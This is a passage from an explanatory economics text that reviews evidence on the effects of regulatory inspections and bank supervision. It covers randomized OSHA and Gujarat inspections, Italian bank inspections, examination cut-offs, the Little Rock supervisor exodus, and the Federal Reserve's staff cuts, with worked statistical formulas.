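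This lottery produced two different results. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, gives the analysis that the economists had specified in advance. Across 13,251 establishments, being selected for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. Inspectors reached only about 80% of those selected, so the reduction per inspection was about 4%, or 0.8 serious injuries. The p-value was 0.07, which means that if inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. The published article, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), reports a reduction of 9%, or 2.4 serious injuries, per inspection over five years.

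Some of the difference comes from workplaces that lost the draw but were inspected later. By the third year after the draw, inspectors had visited 78% of the winners and 24% of the losers. The draw had therefore raised the inspection rate by only 54 percentage points, and dividing 3% by 0.54 to correct for this gives about 5.6%. The correction is rough because the late visits had less time to affect injuries, and the result is still below 9%. The longer follow-up and other choices in the analysis must account for the rest.

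In their 2024 essay, the economists present the federal estimate of 9% as extending the Californian estimate of 9.4%. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the estimate they had committed to beforehand was less than half as large. Inspections probably prevent injuries, but how many is uncertain. Even at the low estimate, inspections look like good value for the agency. If an inspection costs $3,400 on average and prevents 0.8 serious injuries, the agency spends about $4,250 per serious injury prevented, although this leaves out what employers spend on fixing hazards.

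### Extra pollution inspections in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers designed an experiment with the pollution regulator. Of 960 heavily polluting plants, they randomly assigned 481 to extra inspections and left 479 under the usual system. Inspectors had no say in where the extra visits went. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, each treated plant was sure of a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year on average.

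The treated plants received more than twice as many inspections as the others, yet their compliance with pollution limits improved only slightly. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) argue that this was because the extra inspections went to the wrong plants, not because inspections do little. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than on the visits the regulator chose.

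They built a model to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of taking away the regulator's choice of which plants to inspect. In the model, the regulator sees an imperfect signal of how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. Some of the model's key numbers come from the experiment. When the regulator chooses, half of the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may get ten. Simulations imply that the inspections the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

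The factor of three depends on the model, since nobody randomly assigned plants to either chosen or random visits. But the experiment showed directly that random visits found fewer of the worst polluters, so the direction of the estimate is believable.

### A random inspection and a chosen one

Let $\tau$ be the effect of an inspection at a particular plant, and let $D=1$ if the inspectors would choose that plant themselves. A random inspection measures $E[\tau]$, the average over all plants, while the value of the inspectors' own choices is $E[\tau\mid D=1]$. The difference is

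$$E[\tau\mid D=1]-E[\tau]=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(\tau,D)}{P(D=1)}$$

If inspectors tend to pick plants where a visit achieves more, the estimate from randomly assigned inspections understates the value of the visits they choose.

Suppose there are 20 dirty plants and 80 clean ones, and a visit removes 12 tons of pollution at a dirty plant and one ton at a clean one. A random visit then removes $0.2\times12+0.8\times1=3.2$ tons on average. Inspectors with enough staff for 20 visits and a fair idea of where the problems are might choose 12 dirty plants and 8 clean ones, which would remove an average of 7.6 tons per visit, more than twice as much. With perfect information, they would visit only dirty plants and remove 12 tons per visit. Inspectors can therefore do much better than random assignment and still have poor information, which is what Duflo and colleagues conclude about Gujarat.

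Random extra visits can also seem to have little effect because they come on top of the visits that inspectors already make. If a dirty plant gets ten inspections a year, its managers may learn nothing from an eleventh, and a clean plant has little to clean up. The experiment measured the value of adding inspections to everything the regulator was already doing, so its small result is not an argument for stopping the original visits.

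Inspectors' choices aren't always so good, though. OSHA put workplaces on its lists because of injury rates from two years earlier, and some of those rates were probably high by chance. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a statistical model predicted the largest reduction. Going where the model predicted the most injuries would have done nearly as well. The researchers could estimate this only because the lottery had sent inspectors to many kinds of workplace, including some where a visit achieved little, and so produced information that an agency never collects if it always follows its own judgment.

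There are reasons to expect bank examinations to be worth more when supervisors choose the banks than when banks are picked at random. Hirtle and Kovner cite a 1998 study by Berger and Davies, who found that examinations produce new information about a bank's condition, especially at weaker banks. Eisenbach and colleagues also estimate much larger effects for badly rated companies. If the Federal Reserve gave extra supervisory hours to banks drawn at random, most would go to healthy banks and the average benefit would probably be small. That average would be a poor guide to the value of the hours it already spends on weak banks.

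### The Italian banks

The closest thing to a randomised trial of bank examinations is *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020), which uses confidential Bank of Italy records to study surprise inspections of mutual banks between 2010 and 2017. Mutual banks are small local lenders that mostly serve small and medium-sized firms. In each inspection, a team of about five inspectors, most of them from Rome, spent an average of 66 days going through the bank's credit files, internal documents and emails with borrowers.

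The Bank of Italy chooses which banks to inspect in two steps. It first excludes those that pass its standard tests, which leaves about 143 eligible banks in an average year. These are weaker than the rest, with more bad loans and less capital. A computer then ranks the eligible banks using data from off-site monitoring, the time since the last inspection, and each bank's organisation and location. Every part of the country must get a similar share of inspections, and the number of available staff determines how many banks are inspected in each area. On average, inspectors visit 77 of the eligible banks and not the other 66. The economists argue that, among eligible banks, this second step is as good as random. They use a difference-in-differences design, comparing how inspected and uninspected banks change from before the inspections to after.

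#### What the inspections changed

Inspected banks reclassified loans they had been reporting as sound. Their stock of bad loans rose by about 3.6% relative to uninspected banks, and almost all of the increase came in the first quarter after the inspection. This increase may reflect a change in reporting rather than a change in risk. Total lending fell by about 2.5%, then returned to its earlier level after about seven quarters.

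Passalacqua and colleagues overstate these changes when they also describe them as 12% of the stock of bad loans and roughly 10% of lending. They add up the differences in four successive quarters, but the estimates are for the level of loans, so they count a loan four times if a bank reclassifies it in the first quarter and still holds it in the fourth.

To see which borrowers lost credit, the economists looked at firms that borrowed from both an inspected bank and an eligible but uninspected one, which holds each firm's demand for credit fixed. They classed about 4% of the firms as troubled because the inspected bank reclassified their loans as bad within a quarter of the inspection. Inspected banks cut credit to troubled firms by about 66% compared with the uninspected banks, while growth in credit to other firms rose by 3.4%. The temporary fall in lending therefore seems to reflect cuts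 to borrowers who were unlikely to repay.

The 66% should be interpreted with care because defining troubled firms by reclassification nearly guarantees a large number. A bank that has just admitted that a loan is bad will naturally lend the borrower less. However, the economists report consistent results when they identify weak firms from the firms' accounts instead. The inspections also seem to have changed how the banks were run. Directors became more likely to leave, and banks hired more staff for internal control and raised their equity.

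#### How random was it?

The selection rule is secret, and the economists never saw it in full. Supervisors told them that, among eligible banks, it gives more weight to factors other than a bank's quality. But it also uses information from off-site monitoring, which could cause selection bias. Supervisors pick about seven of the banks in each year's plan by hand, sometimes after a tip from a whistle-blower. Inspected and uninspected banks also differed in profitability, which the economists control for.

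The economists' checks are fairly reassuring. Before the inspections, bad loans and lending followed similar paths in the two groups of banks. Among inspected banks, a bank's position in the ranking didn't predict its financial health. But they had no rankings for the uninspected banks, where the comparison matters most.

The most convincing check uses only banks that the supervisor had selected for inspection. Inspections are spread over the year, so the economists compared banks that had already been inspected with banks in the same plan that were still waiting. The reasons for selection can't explain a difference between these banks unless they also affected the month of inspection. Lending fell by 1.2% to 2.0% in this comparison, compared with 1.6% to 2.3% in the main one.

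The study gives good evidence that an inspection makes a weak small bank recognise bad loans and, for a while, lend less. The evidence that supervisors choose banks at random is only moderate, but the timing makes other explanations less plausible, because a bank would have to start reporting more bad loans for unrelated reasons in the same quarter that inspectors arrived. The study doesn't estimate whether inspections prevent failures. Newer research on banks still lacks truly random assignment. For example, *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) examines supervisory actions in Brazil that the authorities didn't assign at random.

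### Why bank supervisors rarely draw lots

American law requires regular examinations of every insured bank, so an agency can't leave half of them unexamined as a control group. Supervisors also have a duty to act on what they know. If an examiner learned that a bank was hiding losses, it would be hard to justify skipping an inspection because the bank had been randomly assigned to the control group. If that bank then failed, the agency would have to explain the experiment to Congress, depositors and any other banks that lost money.

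Such an experiment could do considerable harm. If an agency cut hours by 63% (one unit of log hours) at 100 companies rated 3 or worse to create a control group, Eisenbach and colleagues' estimates imply that about eight more of them would fall into severe stress within a year. The true number may well be lower, but even two or three would be a lot for a study to cause.

On the other side, not knowing what works also has a cost. Supervisors already ration their hours, so some banks get less attention than they could, and the decision rests on judgments that nobody has properly tested. Levine urged Congress to build evaluation into major programs for this reason. Some unpredictability may also be useful in itself. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) makes the point that when inspections are partly random, firms have to stay a little on their toes. (A lottery study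 would miss this benefit, because firms that lose the draw were on their toes too.)

Agencies can randomise many things without neglecting any bank. The simplest is the order of examinations. If 200 banks are due for one this year, the agency could draw lots to decide which go in February and which in October, except for any bank that worries supervisors. The Italian timing comparison is a rough version of this. Random ordering provides a control group only until the last bank has been examined. A gap of eight months is long enough to see banks reclassify loans, but much too short to learn about failures.

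An agency could also assign examiners to banks at random. Gujarat does something similar with the private auditors who check its industrial plants. In a trial with 473 plants, 233 got randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, while the rest kept choosing and paying their own, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programs. Software has assigned auditors at random across the state since March 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. If an agency assigned bank examiners this way, every bank would still get a full examination, and the agency could learn how much the outcome depends on the examiner, but not whether banks need more or fewer examinations.

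A third option is to randomise only extra hours. Supervisors could first send people wherever they think necessary, then assign a small reserve of hours by lot among the banks that just missed out, much as OSHA drew names from its lists of dangerous workplaces. Banks would lose only the supervision that the reserve would otherwise have provided. But as in Gujarat, the randomised hours would be the ones supervisors consider least valuable, so the experiment would probably find a small effect even if the rest of their work were very effective. Agencies can't safely randomise supervision at the banks where they think the stakes are high, which is where they most need to know its effect.

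New rules are easier to randomize, because an agency can introduce them in stages. When the American agencies extended the 18-month examination cycle to more banks in September 2026, they could have chosen half of the newly eligible banks at random to switch immediately and moved the rest a few years later. The banks that waited would have kept their existing schedule in the meantime. Researchers could then have compared the two halves, instead of relying on banks on either side of the new limit.

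## Can legal thresholds and office closures replace an experiment?

Agencies rarely assign supervision at random, but laws and accidents sometimes change a bank's supervision for reasons unrelated to its condition. Economists call such changes natural experiments. In the United States, some supervisory rules start at a fixed bank size, so banks just below and just above that size are treated differently. Supervisors' offices have also sometimes moved or closed, suddenly leaving their banks with less supervision or a stricter supervisor. Because these changes aren't random by design, the researcher has to argue that the rule or event had nothing to do with the banks' prospects.

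### Comparing banks on either side of a line

Suppose the size limit for the 18-month examination cycle is $500 million in assets. A bank with $495 million and a bank with $505 million are much alike, but examiners must visit the second every 12 months. A regression discontinuity design compares firms like these, just above and just below a legal cut-off. If $A$ is a bank's assets, $c$ the cut-off and $Y$ the outcome, the researcher estimates the jump in the average outcome at the cut-off:

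$$J_Y=\lim_{a\uparrow c}E[Y\mid A=a]-\lim_{a\downarrow c}E[Y\mid A=a]$$

The first term is the average outcome as bank size approaches the threshold from below, and the second is the average as it approaches from above. Larger banks may be riskier or safer than smaller ones, but this does not bias the comparison as long as risk changes gradually with size and nothing except the examination schedule changes abruptly at the threshold.

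The legal interval is only a maximum, and examiners can come sooner if a bank worries them. The average gap between examinations, $D$, therefore jumps by less than six months at the line. Researchers allow for this by dividing one jump by the other:

$$\beta=\frac{J_Y}{J_D}$$

Suppose the average gap is 500 days just below the line and 380 days just above it, and bad loans are 1.5% of lending just below and 1.2% just above. Then 120 extra days go with 0.3 percentage points more bad loans, or 0.25 points per 100 days. This is the instrument formula again, with the side of the line as the instrument. Comparing banks by their actual gaps would bring back selection bias.

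The researcher also has to choose how far from the threshold to look. There may be only a few dozen banks within $5 million of it, so chance differences between them can hide the effect of supervision. There are many more within $200 million, but they are less alike, so the estimate depends on how the researcher models the relationship between size and risk.

### Examinations every 12 or 18 months

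Rezende and Wu (2014), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used the examination cut-off to study about 7,500 American banks between 1994 and 2012. The cut-off was $250 million in assets from 1997 to 2006 and $500 million after that, far lower than it is now. To qualify for the longer interval, a bank also had to be well capitalised, have a rating of 1 or 2 both overall and for management, face no formal enforcement action, and not have changed hands recently. They studied banks that met these other conditions, so that only size determined how often the law required an examination. They measured a bank's assets in one year, the gap between its examinations in the next, and its results in the year after that.

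The table shows the estimated change in each outcome, in percentage points, when the gap grows by 100 days. Return on equity is profit as a share of the owners' capital. The other outcomes are shares of total loans.

| | Return on equity | Bad loans | Loans written off | Provisions for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual gaps, no instrument | −0.07 | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Cut-off as instrument | −1.68 | +0.64 | +0.09 | +0.16 |
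| Only banks within $50 million of a cut-off | −2.52 | +0.73 | +0.14 | +0.19 |
| Only national banks | −1.69 | +0.42 | +0.07 | +0.12 |

Longer gaps between examinations lead to lower profits and more bad loans when the instrument is used. Without it, the gap hardly seems to matter, as one would expect if examiners return sooner to weak banks. Federal and state examiners can take turns at state banks, which might distort the comparison, so national banks are a useful check. For national banks alone, the effects on profit and write-offs aren't statistically distinguishable from zero.

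These effects are suspiciously large. A bank that went six months longer between examinations would have about 1.2 percentage points more bad loans and a return on equity 3 percentage points lower. At the small listed companies in Emilio Bisetti's study *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, nonperforming assets averaged only 0.6% of total assets between 2004 and 2007. The comparison is rough, partly because the examination data include the worst years of the financial crisis. Still, the longer cycle means only one fewer examination every three years, and it is hard to see how that could do so much damage to banks that were healthy to begin with.

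The crisis may explain part of it. Rezende and Wu allow for a permanent jump in outcomes at $250 million and another at $500 million, in case banks on either side of those sizes always differ. This is sensible, but it means the estimate comes largely from banks between the two sizes, whose legal interval lengthened in 2006, shortly before the crisis. If the crisis hit these banks harder than the many smaller ones, perhaps because they had lent more to property developers, longer gaps would look more harmful than they were. The best evidence against this is in the third row of the table, where the effect is at least as large when only banks near a cut-off are included. A bank with $270 million in assets should have gone through the crisis much as one with $230 million did.

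Banks might also manage their size to stay below the cut-off. If the managers who take the most risk are also the keenest to avoid examiners, risky banks will collect just below it, and long gaps between examinations will again look harmful. The standard test is to count banks in narrow size bands and check whether there are unusually many just below the cut-off and unusually few just above it. Bisetti (2019), in a draft of *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, ran this test on bank holding companies at $500 million and found no sign of an excess below the cut-off between 2005 and 2007. This is unsurprising, since few owners would give up growth to avoid one examination every three years.

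Other rules that start at the same size are a bigger problem. In early 2006 the Federal Reserve let holding companies with less than $500 million in assets file much shorter reports, and at almost the same time another rule relaxed their capital requirements. Because most banks belong to a holding company, a bank with $480 million in assets often had fewer examinations and a parent with lighter reporting and capital requirements, all starting in the same year, while a bank with $520 million saw none of these changes. Allowing for a permanent jump at $500 million doesn't separate the effects, because all three rules changed together. The problem mostly disappears near $250 million, because the reporting and capital rules changed on both sides of that line. Estimating the effect separately at each threshold would therefore be a good test.

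Dividing by the jump in the actual gap between exams corrects for examiners who come early, but the result then applies only to banks that examiners were willing to leave alone for longer. Looking only at banks with good ratings creates another problem, which affects Eisenbach and colleagues' estimates. When examiners find hidden losses, they lower the bank's rating, and the bank drops out of the comparison. This happens sooner at banks they visit every year, which makes longer gaps look more harmful.

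This is fairly good evidence that longer gaps between examinations do some harm at small, healthy banks, but the true effect is probably much smaller than the figures in the table.

### Shorter reports to the Federal Reserve

The 2006 reporting change is a natural experiment in its own right. Supervisors monitor holding companies off-site by running statistical checks on their financial reports and comparing each company with others of its size. In March 2006 the Federal Reserve raised the size at which companies must file full quarterly reports from $150 million to $500 million. About 1,300 private companies and 91 listed ones stopped filing them and sent a short annual statement instead. According to Bisetti, the number of companies in two of the supervisors' comparison groups fell from 1,425 to 172.

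*The Value of Regulators as Monitors* compares the 91 listed companies with 97 others that had between $500 million and $850 million in assets and kept filing full reports. After the change, the affected companies' market-to-book ratio (the stock-market value of their equity divided by its accounting value) fell by 7% relative to the others. Their Tobin's q (the market value of the whole company, including debt, divided by the accounting value of its assets) fell by 1%. Both figures reflect the same loss, but the second is smaller because equity is only about 9% of these companies' assets. The average affected company lost about $4 million in market value.

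Bisetti argues that shareholders lost from the cut in regulatory requirements because supervisors had been checking managers' figures for them. When the checks weakened, the companies' spending on auditors, consultants and other advisers rose by about 25% relative to the control group, and managers had more room to flatter their results. But the extra spending was only about $27,000 a quarter. In the 2019 draft, Bisetti calculates its present value at a little less than $1 million, or a quarter of the shareholders' loss. The evidence that managers flattered their results is that banks just below the threshold set aside less for loan losses than their circumstances would predict. This was most pronounced during the financial crisis, however, so investors in early 2006 would have needed considerable foresight to mark the shares down for it.

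Companies could not have shrunk to qualify, because eligibility depended on their assets in June 2005 and the Federal Reserve first proposed the change that November. The fall in value is also larger among companies close to $500 million, and it disappears when Bisetti uses a hypothetical threshold of $300 million, $750 million or $1 billion. The gap also did not widen after the end of 2006, when the new examination cut-off would have started to matter.

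The capital rule is harder to dismiss, because it affected the same companies at almost the same time. Bisetti controls for each company's debt and capital, and the result barely changes. He also found that companies that voluntarily kept filing full reports lost about as much value as those that stopped. He takes this to mean that weaker monitoring, not the loss of public information, reduced their value. But the capital rule, or anything else that changed for every company below the threshold, could also explain this finding.

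Even if the estimate is right, it measures shareholder value, which can rise when a bank becomes less safe. Deposit insurance can make an investment profitable on average for a bank's owners even when its expected losses exceed its expected gains. Suppose a bank has $4 million of equity and makes an investment that will gain $10 million or lose $14 million, with equal chances. The owners can lose only their $4 million, so on average they gain $0.5\times10-0.5\times4=3$ million. The insurer covers the other $10 million of the loss, at an average cost of $5 million. Supervisors who forbade this investment would make the bank safer and its shares less valuable. The 7% fall therefore suggests that monitoring benefited owners, but it does not show whether monitoring prevented failures.

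### Comparing changes instead of levels

Bisetti's comparison is a difference-in-differences, like the study of Italian inspections. This design doesn't need a size limit, only an event that affects some banks and not others. If $\bar Y$ is a group's average outcome, the estimate is

$$\left(\bar Y^{\text{after}}_{\text{affected}}-\bar Y^{\text{before}}_{\text{affected}}\right)-\left(\bar Y^{\text{after}}_{\text{unaffected}}-\bar Y^{\text{before}}_{\text{unaffected}}\right)$$

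Suppose risky loans rise from 8% to 15% of assets at banks that lose their supervisors, and from 6% to 8% at the others. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, $7-2=5$ percentage points, so the affected banks' higher starting level doesn't change it.

What it needs is parallel trends. Without the event, the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups:

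$$E[Y^{\text{after}}(0)-Y^{\text{before}}\mid\text{affected}]=E[Y^{\text{after}}(0)-Y^{\text{before}}\mid\text{unaffected}]$$

Here $Y^{\text{after}}(0)$ is what the later outcome would have been if supervision hadn't changed. Nobody can observe this for the affected banks, so researchers check whether the two groups' outcomes moved together before the event. A good match makes the assumption more believable but can't prove it, because something else could have affected the groups differently at the same time.

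Regression to the mean breaks this assumption when examiners choose which banks to watch. An office move avoids that problem if the decision to move had nothing to do with the banks.

### The supervisors who didn't move to Dallas

In the early 1980s, savings and loan associations, or thrifts, held about a quarter of the assets of American deposit-taking institutions, mostly as home mortgages. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. The one in Little Rock covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. In September 1983 it moved to Dallas at a few months' notice and offered its staff little help with relocating. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, report that only two of those who stayed were field supervisors. They divided almost 500 thrifts between them,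 or about 250 each. A few years later, no more than three per supervisor was considered normal.

The office's move to Dallas had little to do with the condition of the thrifts. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, and Arkansas's members of Congress had blocked the move until their influence declined. A government report found that Dallas's only major advantage was that it was easier to reach. Before the move, the bank's president warned that supervisors would be hard to replace.

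Supervision stayed thin for about two years. In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 staff for a six-week examination drive, which gave many thrifts their first full examination in two or three years. Most of the examiners, who collected facts about each thrift, had stayed because they worked for a separate federal office. The number of examinations fell by 28%, though many of the remaining ones lasted only part of a day. But almost all of the supervisors, who judged the quality of a thrift's loans and pressed its directors to make changes, were gone. The study is therefore mainly about the loss of supervisors.

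#### What the thrifts did

Kandrac and Schlusche compare about 170 federally chartered thrifts in the district with federally chartered thrifts elsewhere. Both groups had the same capital requirements and limits on what they could own, so a difference between them shouldn't reflect different rules. The main outcome is the share of assets in commercial property, land development and construction, and subsidiaries that could do things the thrift itself couldn't. Congress had only recently opened much of this business to thrifts, and few of their managers knew it well.

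This share started at about 7.5% of assets, according to an earlier version of the study, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017). After the move, it rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the affected district than elsewhere, and the gap passed 7 points by the end of 1985. The district's thrifts also grew 15% to 21% more than the others. They reported slightly higher capital ratios, but only by counting accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without these items, their capital ratio fell by about one percentage point relative to the others, at a time when many thrifts had very little capital.

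The economists estimate that the extra risk raised the probability of failure by about 5 percentage points, from a base of 26%, and caused roughly 24 more failures at a cost of $5.4 billion. They inferred these failures by measuring the relationship between risky assets, weak capital and failure in other districts, then applying it to the extra risk in this one. An increase of five points across 170 thrifts would be eight or nine failures, so the total of 24 seems to assume that the district's state-chartered thrifts reacted in the same way.

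#### Was it the supervisors or Texas?

The regional economy could also explain the result, since oil and property in Texas boomed and then collapsed at about this time. To check this, Kandrac and Schlusche used commercial banks, which worked in the same places and could make the same kinds of property loan, but which the Home Loan Banks didn't supervise. For each thrift, they picked the two most similar commercial banks in the same district, matching on size, mortgage lending, deposits, capital and whether they were in a city. Risky lending at these banks didn't rise relative to similar banks elsewhere.

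This is strong evidence against a general boom in demand for property loans, but weaker evidence against an explanation specific to thrifts. Thrifts had just gained new powers to lend on commercial property, while commercial banks had been doing it for years. A regional boom might have led thrifts to use these powers sooner, even under normal supervision. But the laws granting them date from 1980 and 1982, and risky lending followed parallel trends in the two groups of thrifts until the office moved.

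Other checks suggest that oil was not the cause. Arkansas and neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to a different district, both had little oil, yet thrifts in Arkansas took on more risk than those in Missouri immediately after the move. Thrifts in Texas reacted about as strongly as those in the rest of the district, whereas a Texan property boom should have affected Texas most. The extra risk-taking was also no greater at thrifts with little capital, which had the most reason to gamble.

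The extra risk-taking stopped growing when the borrowed examiners arrived in 1986, but the price of oil also roughly halved in the first months of that year. Lenders in Texas and Louisiana therefore had good reason to stop expanding even without the examiners, so the timing is not the further confirmation that Kandrac and Schlusche take it to be.

#### One affected district

The study has data on many thrifts, but only one district lost its supervisors. Suppose each district $d$ has its own shock $u_d$ to risky lending over these years, from local politics, property prices or anything else that the researcher hasn't controlled for. With eleven other districts for comparison, the estimate is roughly

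$$\hat\gamma=\gamma+u_9-\frac{1}{11}\sum_{d\neq 9}u_d+\text{noise from individual thrifts}$$

where $\gamma$ is the true effect and 9 is the number of the affected district. More thrifts reduce the last term, but they do nothing about the shocks. If these are independent and have the same variance $\sigma_u^2$, they add $\sigma_u^2(1+\tfrac{1}{11})$ to the variance of the estimate, however many thrifts there are.

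Kandrac and Schlusche calculate their margins of error as if counties were independent of each other. If a shock hits a whole district, those margins are too narrow. A simple alternative is to pretend that each of the twelve districts in turn lost its supervisors, estimate the effect each time, and see where the estimate for the real district ranks. Even if it ranked first, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in twelve, or about 8%, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. The statistics alone therefore can't show that losing supervisors had an effect, and the argument depends on the commercial banks, the comparison of Arkansas with Missouri, and the fact that 37 people resigned for reasons unrelated to the thrifts.

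That case is still probably the best available evidence of what happens when supervision almost disappears. The rules stayed the same, and the thrifts reacted in several ways that careful supervisors would have tried to prevent. How well the case applies to modern banks is less clear, because these thrifts had thin capital, new powers and managers with little experience of the business they were entering.

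### The end of the Office of Thrift Supervision

In 1989 the government replaced the board that oversaw the Home Loan Banks with the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The OTS got a poor reputation of its own during the financial crisis, and Congress abolished it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In 2011 the thrifts it had supervised moved to other agencies, mainly the OCC and the FDIC. Granja and Leuz, in *The Death of a Regulator*, first show that the new supervisors were stricter, then study how this affected lending.

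In theory, strict supervision may reduce lending, because a bank that is forced to admit losses has less capital. But it may also increase lending by pushing a badly run bank to get better at judging borrowers. Granja and Leuz find that former OTS banks increased their small business lending by roughly 10% on average. The increase came mainly from banks with plenty of capital, and especially from those that changed how they were managed after the switch.

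This result can be consistent with what happened in Little Rock, where thrifts expanded because supervision was weak. Those thrifts expanded into property development, which they hardly understood, whereas the OTS study measures loans to small businesses. The pattern across banks in that study also suggests improved management more than recklessness. Neither result means that a change in total lending is good or bad in itself.

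The OTS supervised thrifts across the country, so a boom in Texas can't explain the result. But the affected banks all left the same supervisor in the same year, so the estimate includes the effects of anything else that happened to thrifts as a group in 2011. Thrifts specialised in mortgages, and after the housing crash they had reason to look for other business regardless of who supervised them. Granja and Leuz report that a shift from mortgages to small business loans doesn't fully explain the increase, which leaves open how much it does explain.

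The Dodd-Frank Act also changed many other rules, including some specifically for thrifts and their owners. The switch in supervisors brought different examiners, methods and priorities as well as greater strictness. The result is decent evidence that replacing a lax supervisor need not severely restrict lending, but it doesn't isolate strictness as the cause. Researchers can do that more cleanly where strict and lenient examiners alternate at the same bank.

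### The Federal Reserve's staff cuts

On October 30, 2025, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told staff that she planned to shrink the supervision and regulation division by about 30% through retirements, voluntary departures and payments to people who agreed to leave. The target was roughly 350 employees by the end of 2026, down from a "previous authorized headcount of nearly 500", according to a memo quoted in Reuters' *Fed's Bowman moves to reduce bank-supervision unit by about 30%* (2025). Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, objected that this capacity had taken almost a decade to build and was "being gutted practically overnight", as reported in Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025).

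This national cut in supervisors is a much worse experiment than the sudden loss in Little Rock, first because it would remove few supervisory hours. The division sets policy in Washington, while the regional Reserve Banks supplied 95% of the supervisory hours in Eisenbach and colleagues' data. Even if Washington had supplied the other 5%, a 30% cut there would remove only 1.5% of the total. By the researchers' combined estimate, this would raise the average probability of severe stress by about 0.03 percentage points, which is too little for any study to detect. Washington's staff may matter far more than their hours suggest, since they decide what examiners look for and how firmly to act, but in that case estimates based on hours can't be used to predict the effect of losing them.

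The size of the cut is also uncertain. An authorised headcount counts posts, some of which may have been vacant. Banking Dive reports that the division's director and two of his deputies had left months before the announcement. According to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026), Bowman completed the reorganisation in June 2026, dividing the unit into four groups from July 12, and her memo about it didn't mention job cuts. By October, *美联储拟大改银行监管机制*, an article by 杨 on a Chinese financial news site, listed staff reductions among the changes Bowman had already made, but gave no figure. As a baseline, a researcher would need the number of employees in Washington and at each Reserve Bank on the day before the announcement, which lawmakers requested in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website.

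The departures weren't random, either. The people who leave under a voluntary scheme are often those who can retire or find a better job, so the division may lose more experience than a headcount shows. The same was true in Little Rock, but thrifts in eleven other districts kept their supervisors. The Washington division oversees supervision in every Federal Reserve district, which leaves no unaffected district for comparison. Banks under the OCC or the FDIC might serve as a control group, but those agencies changed their own rules on matters requiring attention in August 2026.

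Above all, the Federal Reserve changed what its supervisors do at the same time. It issued new operating principles to its supervision staff one day before the announcement, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Releases Internal Memo Outlining Changed Approach to Bank Supervision* (2025). Bowman also told the division to rely more on examinations by a bank's main federal regulator, Banking Dive reports. Capital rules are changing as well. In a February 2026 speech published by the Federal Reserve, Bowman described changes to the treatment of mortgages and to the extra capital required of the most systemically important banks.

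Suppose the staff cut has effect $\alpha$ on bank risk, the new instructions and rules have effect $\beta$, and the two together have an additional effect $\kappa$, because fewer people may do less harm if they also have less to check. A comparison of banks before and after 2025 gives at best

$$\Delta Y=\alpha+\beta+\kappa+\text{changes in the economy}$$

To separate $\alpha$ from the rest, a researcher would need some banks that lost staff under the old rules, or some that got the new rules with the old staff, but the Federal Reserve made both changes everywhere at once. If bank failures rise, critics can blame the staff cuts and defenders can blame the economy. If failures stay low, the lost staff may not have been needed, or the trouble may not have surfaced yet.

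Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reports that in October 2026 Bowman announced that supervision would be organised into five regions, each under one leader, and that banks would have to be bigger before tougher standards apply. The Federal Reserve will also consider updating its size thresholds automatically every five years, 杨 reports. Those updates would give researchers a newly affected group of banks at regular intervals. But banks could anticipate each change and plan their growth around it, and where capital, liquidity and stress-test requirements all start at the same size, comparing banks above and below that threshold would measure their combined effect.

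## What do banks that draw a stricter examiner show?

Small state-chartered banks provide a cleaner test of strictness than the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision does. Federal and state examiners take turns examining these banks, and the federal examiners are usually stricter. Whose turn it is depends largely on the calendar. When the financial crisis began in September 2008, some of the banks were due for a federal examination next and others for a state one, for reasons that had little to do with their financial health.

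### How the rotation works

A bank with a state charter has two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and the FDIC if it hasn't. Until the 1990s, such a bank could face a federal and a state examination in the same year. To reduce the burden on banks, Congress told the agencies in the Riegle Act of 1994 to work out when a state examination could replace a federal one. Since then, state and federal examinations have generally alternated on the usual 12- or 18-month cycle.

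Only fairly healthy banks take part in the rotation. They normally need a rating of 1 or 2 and less than $10 billion in assets. A bank in trouble drops out and sees federal examiners more often.

The ideal way to compare the two kinds of examiner would be to have both rate the same bank independently on the same day. The rotation comes close to this, because both rate the same bank a year or so apart, in an order that doesn't depend on how the bank is doing.

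### Federal examiners rate the same bank more harshly

Federal examiners downgrade banks almost twice as often as state examiners do, as Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found. They used about 45,000 ratings of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010 to estimate

$$R_{it}=\alpha_i+\lambda_t+\delta F_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $R_{it}$ is bank $i$'s rating in quarter $t$, and $F_{it}$ equals 1 if a federal agency led the examination. $\alpha_i$ is the bank's usual rating and $\lambda_t$ is the general state of banking that quarter, so $\delta$ is estimated by comparing each bank with itself. The estimate is 0.095 points, which is the gap that would result if federal examiners rated about one bank in ten a full notch worse than state examiners would have.

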